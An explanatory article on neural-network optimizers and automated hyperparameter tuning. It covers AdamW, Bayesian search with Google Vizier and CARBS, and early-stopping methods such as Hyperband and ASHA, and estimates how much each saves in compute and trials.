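# Learned optimizers and automated hyperparameter tuning: how much they speed up and cheapen AI training

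## What are hyperparameters and optimizers, and what does a poor choice cost?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until the network does its task well. Before training starts, someone has to choose an optimizer, the rule that turns information about the network's errors into changes in its weights. They also have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training itself doesn't adjust, such as how far to move the weights at each step or how many examples to process at once.

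Yu and Zhu (2020), in *Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, trace attempts to automate the choice of hyperparameters back to the early 1990s. Most such tools launch many training runs with different settings and compare the results. Learned optimizers replace the hand-written update rule itself with a small neural network. Both could make training cheaper, but saving an engineer a week of trial and error does not necessarily lower the computing bill for a large model.

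### From loss to weight update

A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Moving each weight slightly against its gradient should therefore lower the loss.

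Computing the gradient over all the training data before every weight update would be far too slow, so the training program uses a small sample, called a batch, for each update. A training step consists of computing the gradient on one batch and updating the weights once. The language models in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) train on batches of about a million tokens, so training on 24 billion tokens takes about 23,000 steps.

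The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on the current batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales the update. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of batch. People usually add momentum, which means the optimizer keeps a running sum of gradients, $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t$, and moves the weights by $\eta\, m_t$ instead. With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient from ten steps back still contributes about a third of its original size.

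### Why the best learning rate lies near failure

A loss with only two weights is enough to show why the learning rate matters so much. Take a bowl that is shallow in one direction and steep in the other:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + 100\,y^2\right)$$

The curvatures are 1 and 100, and the minimum is at zero, so $x$ and $y$ are the remaining errors. The gradient is $(x, 100y)$, so each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta$ and $y$ by $1-100\eta$. Shrinking $x$ a hundredfold takes $\ln(0.01)/\ln(1-\eta)$ steps.

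| Learning rate | Each step multiplies $x$ by | Each step multiplies $y$ by | Steps to shrink $x$ a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.9 | about 4,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | about 460 |
| 0.018 | 0.982 | −0.8 | about 250 |
| 0.021 | 0.979 | −1.1 | diverges |

In the last row, $x$ still shrinks and would reach its target after 217 steps. But $y$ overshoots the bottom of the bowl at every step and lands 10% further away on the other side, so by then it is nearly a billion times its starting value.

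The online article *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the general rule that gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss converges only if the learning rate stays below 2 divided by the largest curvature, which is 0.02 here. The fastest rate is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvatures. Here that is about 0.0198, just 1% below the limit, and it needs about 230 steps. A rate 5% over the limit prevents convergence, while one 10% under it takes only a tenth more steps than the fastest rate. A rate of 0.001 takes twenty times as many steps as the fastest rate.

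The best learning rate also depends on the optimizer. The article's formulas for momentum give ideal settings of $\eta \approx 0.033$ and $\beta \approx 0.67$ for this bowl, and with them both errors shrink a hundredfold within 45 steps. Plain gradient descent would diverge at that learning rate.

In real networks, unlike in the bowl, the curvature changes as the weights move. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracked the largest curvature during the training of standard image classifiers, with gradients computed on the full training set. Training typically ran at the point where that curvature equals $2/\eta$. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that large networks often exceed this limit without becoming unstable, so the bowl's limit is only a rough guide to where instability starts.

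### AdamW

In the bowl, a single learning rate has to serve both directions: the steep one caps it and the shallow one pays for the cap. AdamW, long the usual optimizer for language models, eases this by scaling the step separately for each weight. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived it from an earlier optimizer, Adam. In the form now common, the update is:

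$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})$$
$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$
$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$
$$d_t = \frac{\hat m_t}{\epsilon + \sqrt{\hat v_t}}$$
$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(d_t + \lambda w_t)$$

- $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient. At the default $\beta_1 = 0.9$ it covers roughly the last ten steps.
- $v_t$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and so tracks how large each weight's gradients have been. The default $\beta_2 = 0.999$ covers about a thousand steps; recent language-model runs often use 0.98, or about fifty.
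- $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ correct for the fact that both averages start at zero.
- $d_t$ divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size. On the very first step it comes out at almost exactly +1 or −1, so every weight moves by about $\eta$, whether its gradient is large or tiny. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.
- The last term, $\lambda w_t$, is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. With $\eta = 0.002$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, it shrinks the weights by 0.02% per step.

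Copying a value of $\lambda$ between implementations is risky because the last term has two versions, in which the same $\lambda$ means very different things. PyTorch, a standard software library, multiplies the decay by the base learning rate, while Loshchilov and Hutter did not, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out. Separating decay from the gradient still made tuning easier. In Loshchilov and Hutter's image-classification tests of the older SGD formulation, the good settings lay along a diagonal, so changing either the learning rate or the decay alone made results worse. After the separation, people could tune the two more or less independently.

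The learning rate usually changes during a run, following a schedule. Most schedules start with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero to a peak, and then lower it again. GPT-3 and Llama 2 used a cosine curve that falls to 10% of the peak. Other schedules lower the rate in a straight line to zero, or hold it at the peak for most of the run and lower it only near the end. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) explain the fall as a trade-off between moving the weights quickly away from their random starting values, which a high rate does early on, and averaging out the noise from small batches, which a low rate does later.

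A training run therefore has quite a few hyperparameters to set. One AdamW run in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) used a peak learning rate of 0.002, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.98$, $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$, weight decay of 0.2, 2,000 warmup steps, a linear decay of the learning rate to zero, and a cap of 2.0 on the overall size of the gradient.

All of these are hyperparameters, because gradient descent adjusts the model's weights and leaves these values unchanged. A learned optimizer adds another set of numbers, the parameters of the small network that computes the updates. Its designers fit these parameters beforehand by meta-training, which means training the optimizer itself on many training tasks, and then normally leave them fixed. For someone training a new model, they are constants in the update rule, like $\beta_1$ or $\epsilon$, but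 there are far too many to pick by hand.

### What a wrong setting costs

Bergsma and colleagues trained a language model with 610 million parameters (roughly its number of weights, the usual measure of size) at six peak learning rates, each about double the last. With the cosine schedule, the best peak, 0.002, gave a loss of 2.590. Halving it gave 2.598 and doubling it gave 2.604. At an eighth of the best rate the loss was 2.707, and at four times the best rate the run failed to produce a usable loss. As with the bowl, results worsened gradually as the rate fell below the best value, but training failed abruptly when the rate was too high.

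A difference of 0.1 in loss means little until it is converted into compute. The usual conversion is the speedup: the steps, tokens or time that a baseline needs to reach a given loss, divided by what the new method needs. If the baseline needs compute $C$ and the new method has a compute speedup of $s$, the new method needs $C/s$, and the fraction saved is

$$1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

A speedup of 1.1 times saves 9% of the compute, and a speedup of 2 times saves 50%. Raising the speedup from 2 to 4 times saves only another 25% of the original compute.

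*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) measures speedup in tokens. It fits a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data, uses the curve to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, and divides that by the amount the other optimizer used. This ratio overstates the compute saved if the other optimizer does more arithmetic per step. For example, if each step takes 10% more compute, a token speedup of 1.1 saves no compute.

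Their curve can also be used to convert the losses that Bergsma and colleagues measured into rough token speedups, although the two teams used different text. Correcting a learning rate that is off by a factor of two gives an estimated speedup of about 1.07 if the rate was too low and 1.13 if it was too high. Correcting one that is eight times too low gives about 2.4. These estimates are consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that retuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe sped up training by up to a factor of two.

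The learning-rate schedule can matter as much as the peak rate. Bergsma and colleagues found that their 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss on 80 tokens per parameter, with the learning rate falling linearly to zero, than on 200 tokens per parameter, with the rate falling to 10% of its peak. That is a speedup of at least 2.5 times, or at least 60% fewer tokens. Some of this gain probably reflects a weak baseline, because both runs used the same peak rate, and on long runs the 10% schedule does better with a lower one. In a smaller model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, decaying to zero lowered the loss by 2.8% when both schedules shared a peak rate, but by only 1.6% when each used its own best rate.

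### Grid search and random search

The obvious way to find good settings is to run trials, which are complete or partial training runs that each test one set of hyperparameters. Grid search picks a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. This works well for one or two settings and remains common. *SOLAR* (2026), for example, used it to tune AdamW's peak learning rate and weight decay. But the number of trials multiplies with every setting added. Wen and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters for AdamW, and a grid with four values for each would take 65,536 trials. They instead varied one setting at a time and kept the changes that helped. On one small model, doubling the warmup cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size then cut it to 3.263.

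Random search draws every setting at random from a chosen range. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that it usually beats grid search, because only a few hyperparameters matter much for any given task. Suppose there are two settings and only the learning rate matters. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine trials, while random search tests nine. A grid over only the settings that matter would do as well, but nobody knows in advance which those are. In Bergstra and Bengio's tests on small image-classification tasks, the learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings varied by data set.

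"Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization" compared random search with the grid search in an earlier study, which had tuned seven hyperparameters on grids averaging 100 trials. Eight random trials matched or beat the grids. When the search was widened to include ways of preprocessing the data, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more, it found better models than the narrower search had.

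If a fraction $v$ of the search space gives good results, the chance that at least one of $T$ random trials lands in it is $1-(1-v)^T$. For $v = 5\%$, 59 trials give a 95% chance of at least one good result, regardless of the number of hyperparameters.

This is why random search is the baseline for more elaborate methods. It takes a few lines of code, all its trials can run at once, and a crashed trial doesn't affect the others. To beat it, a method has to reach the same loss with fewer trials, or a lower loss with the same number. Beating grid search is weak evidence for a new method, since random search already does that.

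Random search can be improved on, since it ignores the results of its earlier trials. On a harder problem with 32 hyperparameters, Bergstra and Bengio found that it only equalled a mix of expert judgement and grid search on four of seven data sets, and beat it on one. When only the learning rate is being tuned, however, a more sophisticated method can add little. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) estimated the best learning rate by fitting a curve through the results of a few trials. The estimate from five trials was within about 4% of the estimate from eight, and the resulting error in loss was at most 0.04%.

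### Three kinds of saving

Five trials are cheap for a small model and out of the question for one that takes months to train. So the value of a tool depends on which cost it reduces:

- **Final-run compute** is what the full-size run that produces the finished model uses. A better optimizer or better settings reduce it by $1 - 1/s$.
- **Search cost** is the total compute spent on trials before the final run. A method that needs fewer or shorter trials reduces it.
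- **Staff time** is the time people spend choosing settings, launching trials and reading the results.

An invented example shows how differently the first two behave. A team runs twenty trials of 500 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) and then a final run of 1,000 GPU-hours. Halving the number of trials saves 5,000 GPU-hours, while a compute speedup of 1.1 in the final run saves 91. If the same trials prepare for a final run of a million GPU-hours, halving them still saves 5,000, about half a percent of the total, while the speedup saves about 91,000.

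Automated tuning can save staff time even when it uses more compute. Yu and Zhu describe it as replacing human effort with computation, and a team may be happy to run more trials than an expert would have needed if that frees the expert for other work.

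## How does Bayesian search pick the next setting, and what has Google Vizier done with it?

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial, whereas random search ignores earlier results. This usually adds seconds of calculation between trials and is meant to reduce the number of trials needed. Google Vizier, Google's in-house tuning service, is one of the largest systems built on Bayesian optimization.

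### From past trials to the next one

The search repeats four steps:

1. Collect the settings and results of all finished trials.
2. Fit a model that predicts the result of any untried setting and says how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Score the untried settings with an acquisition function, a formula that combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number.
4. Run a trial at the setting with the best score, then return to step 1.

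The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. A formula called the kernel turns the distance between two settings into a correlation, $\rho$, which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for settings far apart. Suppose that, before any trials, the model predicts a loss of $m$ everywhere, with a standard deviation of $s$. One trial then gives a loss of $y$. If we ignore noise, the prediction $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for an untried setting become:

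$$\mu = m + \rho\,(y - m), \qquad \sigma = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Near the finished trial, the prediction moves almost all the way to the observed loss and the uncertainty nearly vanishes. Far from it, both barely change. The same principle applies with more trials, but the weight of each trial comes from solving a set of linear equations. In a simple implementation, the computation required grows with the cube of the number of trials.

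The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best loss so far, $y^*$, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI} = (y^* - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Another choice is the upper confidence bound, which scores a setting as if it will turn out rather better than predicted:

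$$\mathrm{UCB} = \mu + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$$

This version applies when higher results are better, as with accuracy. For a loss, the search picks the setting with the lowest $\mu - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$. A larger $\sqrt{\beta}$ makes the search try more unexplored settings.

In this example, $m = 2.70$, $s = 0.10$, $\sqrt{\beta} = 1.8$, and the only finished trial has a loss of 2.60. The table compares three untried learning rates at different distances from the tested one.

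| Distance from the finished trial | $\rho$ | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Chance of beating 2.60 | Expected improvement | $\mu - 1.8\,\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.9 | 2.61 | 0.044 | 41% | 0.0128 | 2.53 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.087 | 28% | 0.0152 | 2.49 |
| Far | 0.2 | 2.68 | 0.098 | 21% | 0.0114 | 2.50 |

Both acquisition functions score the medium-distance setting highest, although its predicted loss is 0.04 worse than the close setting's. The close setting is more likely to beat 2.60, but probably not by much. A rule based only on the chance of improvement would select the close setting, and would tend to keep the search near the first decent result.

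Bayesian search gets harder as the number of settings grows. *Tune As You Scale* (Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues, 2023) points out that the search space grows exponentially, so uncertain regions always remain, and a search over the whole space can use too many trials exploring them. Many newer methods therefore restrict new trials to a "trust region" around earlier ones.

### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

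The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), included in popular tuning packages such as Optuna and Hyperopt, is the common alternative to a Gaussian process. It estimates where good settings tend to lie instead of predicting the loss at each setting. As Watanabe (2023) describes in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, TPE splits the finished trials into a good group, for example the best 15%, and a group with the rest. It then estimates each group's density across the search space, $l(x)$ for the good trials and $g(x)$ for the rest, draws candidates from $l$, and runs the one with the highest ratio $l(x)/g(x)$.

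Watanabe notes that this ratio ranks settings by their chance of landing in the good group, so TPE tends to search near past successes. The size of that group is itself a setting of TPE, and it affects how strong this tendency is. After 100 trials, the 15% rule puts 15 trials in the group, while a later rule, which uses a share of $0.25/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ trials, puts in only three. The choice can matter a great deal. On one mathematical test function, the 15% rule needed around 500 trials to find the best region, while the later rule needed around 100.

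TPE handles settings that exist only under certain conditions well, such as the dropout rate of a third layer in a network that may have only two. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that it is also easy to run in parallel. But Yu and Zhu report that Gaussian processes do better when settings interact strongly, because TPE doesn't model the interactions. For example, people often have to change learning rate and batch size together.

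### Google Vizier

*Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes a service that runs this kind of search. The user creates a study, which lists the settings to tune, their allowed ranges and the result to maximize or minimize. The user's program then requests a suggestion, runs a trial with it and reports the result. Vizier needs no access to the model or its training data. Its developers can also change the search algorithm without users having to rewrite their code. LLMTuna, a tool introduced in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), uses the same loop but has a language model propose the next setting.

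In 2017, Vizier's default for studies of under a thousand trials was a Gaussian process with expected improvement. By 2024, it had replaced expected improvement with the upper confidence bound, with $\sqrt{\beta} = 1.8$, according to *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). "Bandit" refers to the problem of a gambler at a row of slot machines, who has to divide coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

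Much of the algorithm deals with practical problems that the basic loop ignores:

- **The first trial** goes in the centre of the search space, since users tend to choose ranges that contain the best setting.
- **Bad results** can distort the predictions, so Vizier compresses the differences among results worse than the median and stretches those among the best. It gives a failed trial a score below the worst successful one, which steers later trials away from, say, learning rates that make training diverge.
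- **Corners of the search space** are far from any finished trial and therefore very uncertain. With a coefficient as high as 1.8, the search would waste early trials there. Vizier starts by keeping every setting within a fifth of its range from its value in some earlier trial, and gradually relaxes the limit.
- **Parallel trials** could end up being near-copies of one another. But in the formula for $\sigma$ above, the uncertainty depends on where the trials are and not on their results. Vizier can therefore count unfinished trials when calculating it. After choosing one setting by upper confidence bound, it fills the rest of a batch with the most uncertain settings among those that still look promising.

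Vizier can also use results from earlier studies, which helps a team that retunes an expensive production model every year and can run only a few trials each time. It fits a Gaussian process to the oldest study, fits a second to the first one's errors on the next study, and so on, then adds up the predictions. As the current study gathers data, its results gradually outweigh the older ones, which limits the harm from an unhelpful earlier study.

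Golovin and colleagues tested this on mathematical functions with ten settings, running 30 studies in a row with only six trials each. By the end, the average gap between the best result found and the best possible one was 37% of the gap for random search. The model could have learned very little about a ten-dimensional space from six trials alone.

Vizier has two rules for stopping unpromising trials early. One uses a Gaussian process to predict a trial's final result from its progress, and stops the trial if it is unlikely to beat the best one. In tests on deep neural networks, this rule gave comparable results with about 50% fewer CPU-hours. The other, the median rule, stops a trial if its best result so far is worse than the median of the finished trials' running averages at the same step. Golovin and colleagues tested it on problems that included an image classifier with 16 hyperparameters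 and a small language model with 12. They found that it was two to three times faster than random search and never lost the best trial. Both figures concern search cost, and both gains come from early stopping, which also works with random search, so they are not evidence that Bayesian suggestions are better. Successive halving and Hyperband take early stopping much further.

Long searches on shared machines also have to survive crashes. Vizier keeps every study in a database, so a restarted server can continue its work. If a machine running a trial fails, it receives the same suggestion after restarting and can resume from a saved copy of the partly trained model.

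Vizier needs only settings and a score, so it can tune things that have nothing to do with computing. In *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues used it to develop chocolate chip cookies over 144 experiments. At Google's Pittsburgh office, volunteers compared small batches with a control cookie. At its California headquarters, bakers made about 1,000 cookies per recipe, and chefs could change a suggestion before baking as long as they reported the change. The best Californian recipe scored an average of 5.4, where 5 meant very good and 6 excellent. It had much less sugar than one of the two best Pittsburgh recipes, which also included cayenne pepper. Tastes differed so much between the sites that the Pittsburgh data probably helped less in California than the team had expected. The team didn't compare Vizier with a rival search, so the experiment can't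 show how efficient the method is.

According to Song, Zhang and colleagues, Vizier had tuned more than 70 million objectives across Google by 2024. An objective can be anything from a model's loss to the layout of a web page, so this figure measures how much people use the service but gives little indication of how much compute it has saved.

Google also sells a version to cloud customers. *Open Source Vizier* (Song, Perel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a free version, written in Python, that anyone can run on their own servers. At first it lacked Google's default algorithm, which was proprietary. The 2024 release added a Python reproduction of that algorithm.

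### How many trials does it save?

The best evidence comes from a 2020 contest, which Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. Sixty-five teams submitted search algorithms, which the organizers ran on 60 hidden tuning problems. Each algorithm had 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of eight parallel trials. Scores were scaled from 0, for doing no better than one random guess, to 100, for always finding the best known setting. The organizers then calculated how many random trials it would take to reach each score. The table shows the winner and some existing packages with their default settings.

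| Method | Score after 128 trials | Random trials needed to match it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |
| Hyperopt (TPE) | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
| Ax (Gaussian process) | 87.0 | 1,516 | 11.8 |
| TuRBO (Gaussian processes with trust regions) | 88.9 | 2,756 | 21.5 |
| Winning entry (Huawei) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |

Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search. The organizers had set out to show that Bayesian methods were better, but the result is hard to attribute to favourable test cases because the problems were hidden. The second-placed team scored 92.9 by taking half its suggestions from TuRBO and half from another free package, so existing free software could provide most of the gain.

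The ratios still exaggerate what most users would save. Random search improves very slowly after its first hundred or so trials, so it needs a huge number of extra trials to match a slightly better score. A team that would have stopped at 128 random trials would get a better result from the same number of trials by switching, or a similar result from somewhat fewer, but it wouldn't save 15,384 trials. The contest also used small, standard models that run on ordinary processors, such as decision trees and simple neural networks, so we can't tell from it whether the ratios hold for language models.

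The advantage also shrinks when there are many settings. On mathematical test functions, Golovin and colleagues compared several methods with random search given twice as many trials, and concluded that random search was highly competitive only with more than about 16 settings. Vizier has since improved. In Song, Zhang and colleagues' tests, mostly on functions with 20 settings and 100 trials, it matched or beat most rival packages, several of which fell behind as the number of settings grew. The developers ran these tests themselves, though, and the functions only imitate the difficulties of real tuning.

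Better settings can also shorten the final training run. Fetterman and colleagues built a Bayesian search called CARBS, which predicts both the performance and the training time of each setting and looks for improvements at every level of training time. Reinforcement learning is notoriously sensitive to its settings, and they used CARBS to tune 13 hyperparameters of a standard method on 16 video games. The tuned version matched the best earlier results, which also came from tuned methods, in a quarter of the training time, excluding the search.

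There is much less evidence on savings in staff time. Song, Perel and colleagues say that Vizier has saved Google significant computing and human resources, but give no figures. Automated tuning clearly has manual work to replace. Fetterman and colleagues cite an informal 2022 survey in which nearly half of researchers tuned by hand and fewer than a third used more than 25 trials. Turner and colleagues report that only 6–7% of papers at two leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 used anything more elaborate than manual tuning, grid search or random search.

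### Use on large language models

Song, Perel and colleagues say that Vizier "regularly tunes language model training" at Google, but they don't name models or sizes. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed example in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*. They used Vizier to decide what share of a language model's pretraining text should come from each source, such as websites, books or code. They first trained up to 25 proxy models of 280 million parameters on different mixtures, along with one small model for each source. They used the results to build a formula that predicts the loss of any mixture. Vizier then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

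Vizier's trials used almost no compute because each one evaluated a formula instead of training a model. The search's compute went into training the small models. The chosen mixture gave a 1-billion-parameter model a lower loss than mixtures from two earlier methods did. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) cites two other methods from 2025 that apply Bayesian optimization to the same problem.

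The most fully documented use of Bayesian search on a large model is by the AI company Imbue, which used CARBS rather than Vizier. *Open-sourcing CARBS* describes how Imbue prepared a language model with 70 billion parameters. The company first ran more than 1,400 trials, 80 at a time, tuning 21 values to choose the data mixture and related settings. It then ran more than 400 trials to tune the model's shape, learning rates, batch size and amount of data. The models in these trials had between 300 million and 3 billion parameters. Imbue extrapolated the trends to larger sizes, checked them with a 7-billion-parameter model, and then trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens.

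The small trials accurately predicted the final model's performance. Imbue also says in *Training a 70B model from scratch* that the large run worked on the first attempt with little instability. Avoiding a failed run of that size could save more compute than a modest speedup. But Imbue didn't train a second 70-billion-parameter model with conventional settings, so nobody knows what speedup the search gave. The finished model was roughly level with Meta's Llama 2 70B on most of Imbue's tests and somewhat worse overall.

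The search also produced at least one false lead, a filter that removes web pages based on how predictable their text is. Follow-up tests on larger models found no benefit from it. With so many trials and settings, some patterns will appear by chance, and others may hold only for small models.

### When are the trials too expensive?

An obvious objection is that Bayesian optimization learns from finished trials, while the developers of the largest models usually train them only once. For a single final run, the sums are simple. Suppose the search takes $n$ trials, each costing a fraction $f$ of the final run with default settings, and the settings it finds give a compute speedup of $s$. The search saves compute only if

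$$n f < 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

With 100 trials and a speedup of 1.1, each trial must use less than 0.09% of the final run's compute. With a speedup of 2, the limit is 0.5%. If the trials are full-size, $f$ is 1 and the condition can never hold, because even one extra trial uses more compute than any speedup could save.

Imbue's case shows how small the trials need to be. A common estimate of training compute is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, a trial with 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter takes about 0.13% of the compute of Imbue's final run. A hundred such trials would use more compute than a 1.1x speedup saves. A trial with 300 million parameters takes about 0.001%, so even a thousand would use only around 1%.

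Waiting time also limits the search. Running eight trials at once, as in the 2020 contest, cuts 128 trials to 16 rounds but doesn't reduce the compute. If each trial took two months, 16 rounds would still take more than two and a half years. Larger batches shorten the wait, but the search then has to choose more trials before seeing the results of the others.

Full-size trials therefore make sense only if the settings will be reused in many later runs, as with a production model that a company keeps retraining, or if each trial is short. Fine-tuning, a brief round of further training on a narrower task, is often short enough even for a very large model. After pretraining, Imbue reduced the batch size and used CARBS to search for fine-tuning settings on the 70-billion-parameter model itself. The loss on its test questions fell from 0.192 to 0.169. A search for pretraining settings at that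 size has to rely on proxy models.

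## What is saved by stopping poor runs early or copying good ones?

A search that trains every trial to the end uses most of its compute on settings it will discard. Vizier's stopping rules reduce that waste by ending individual trials that fall behind. Successive halving and the methods built on it go much further by starting many trials and stopping nearly all of them on a fixed schedule. Population-based training also stops poor runs, but restarts each one from a copy of a better run.

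### Tuning as a bandit problem

Each setting can be treated as a slot machine in a bandit problem. A pull trains that model a little further and reveals its latest loss. Only the final choice of machine matters, so a bad pull wastes only compute. The search can always draw another setting, so the number of machines is unlimited. Unlike a real slot machine, which has fixed odds, a setting has a loss that follows a learning curve towards a final value nobody knows beforehand.

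How long must two trials run before the search can tell which is better? Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, give a simple condition. Suppose the two settings would end with losses $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, where $\nu_1$ is the lower, and that each trial's current loss is within $\gamma$ of its final value. The current losses must be in the right order once

$$\gamma < \frac{\nu_2 - \nu_1}{2}$$

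A search can tell a final loss of 2.60 from one of 2.80 once each trial is within 0.10 of its final value. Telling 2.60 from 2.62 requires both trials to be within 0.01, which may take nearly the whole run. A search can therefore drop terrible settings early and should save its long trials for settings with similar losses, although choosing wrongly between two nearly equal settings does little harm.

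### Successive halving with 81 settings

Successive halving trains every setting for the same short time, keeps the best ones, trains those for longer, and repeats until one is left. Karnin and colleagues devised it in 2013 for finding the best of several slot machines with fixed odds. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, showed that it also works when losses follow unknown learning curves.

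The original version drops half the settings in each round, but people often keep only a third or a quarter. A search that starts with 81 settings and uses a reduction factor of 3 keeps the best third in each round and makes their trials three times as long. Trial length might be measured in passes over the training data.

| Round | Settings | Length of each trial | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
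| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| Total | | | 405 |

Training all 81 settings to the end would take 6,561 units, about 16 times as much. The total is 405 if every round restarts its trials from scratch. If the program saves the partly trained models and resumes them, the later rounds take 54 units each and the total falls to 297.

With 405 units, random search could run five full-length trials. If 5% of all settings are good, five random draws have a 23% chance of including at least one good setting, compared with 98% for the 81 draws that successive halving starts with. Successive halving can still fail by discarding the good settings during its four rounds of cuts.

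### How Hyperband hedges over when to stop

With a fixed amount of compute, researchers can test many settings in short trials or a few settings in long ones. Short trials are better if bad settings can be identified early; otherwise, longer trials are better. Nobody knows which is true of a new problem until they have run some trials.

Hyperband tries several answers in turn. It runs successive halving repeatedly with different starting points, called brackets. Li and colleagues give this example for a full length of 81 and a reduction factor of 3:

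| Bracket | Settings at the start | First trial length | Settings trained in full | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 1 | 405 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 1 | 324 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 243 |
| 4 | 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
| 5 | 5 | 81 | 5 | 405 |

The last bracket is plain random search. Together the five brackets test 128 settings using 1,701 units, the compute of 21 full-length trials. The later brackets contain some long trials in case early results are useless, but most of their compute is unnecessary if early results are reliable.

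In the main experiment, the team tuned eight hyperparameters of a small image classifier on three data sets. It ran each search ten times, each time with enough compute for 50 full-length trials. Hyperband found good settings more than 20 times faster than random search, measured in training steps across all trials. With an early-stopping rule added, SMAC, a Bayesian method, was at most seven times faster than random search. After using the compute of five full trials, Hyperband often had a result as good as the other methods had after 50.

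On a data set of house numbers from street photographs, however, SMAC with early stopping beat Hyperband. On the other two data sets, repeating only the first bracket beat every other method, including the full Hyperband, so hedging across brackets made the results worse.

The method saved computation during the search, but the resulting classifier was only about as good as earlier ones. After extra training, its error rate on one data set was 17.0%. The best published result from a human expert with the same network was 18%, and two earlier Bayesian searches had reached 17.2% and 15.0%, though Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 15.0% result.

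### How ASHA removes the waiting

Successive halving can't begin a round until every trial in the previous one has finished, so one slow or crashed trial can leave many machines in a cluster idle. Asynchronous successive halving (ASHA) removes this wait. When a machine becomes free, ASHA takes a trial that ranks in the top third (for a reduction factor of 3) of those finished so far at the same length and trains it for longer. If there is none, it starts a trial with a new setting.

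Some of these promotions are mistakes, because better trials finish later. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, estimate that after $n$ trials in the first round, about $\sqrt{n}$ promotions are wrong. This means about 10 wrong promotions after 100 trials and about 100 after 10,000, so the share of promotions that are wrong shrinks as the search grows.

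ASHA was tested on two small image-classification tasks. On the first, one machine needed nearly 400 minutes to find a good setting. With 25 machines, ASHA tried more than 1,000 settings in just over 40 minutes and found a good one in about the time it takes to train a single model. This cut the wait to about a tenth, but total machine time rose about 2.5 times, to roughly 1,000 machine-minutes. On the second, harder task, the wait fell from about 700 minutes to under 25, and total machine time stayed roughly the same.

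The largest test ran for weeks on 500 workers and tuned a recurrent network, an older type of language model. ASHA found a setting with a perplexity below 80 about three times faster than Vizier. Perplexity is another way to express a language model's loss, and lower is better. The best model reached 76.6, compared with 78.4 for an earlier team's published model of the same type, an improvement of about 0.02 in loss.

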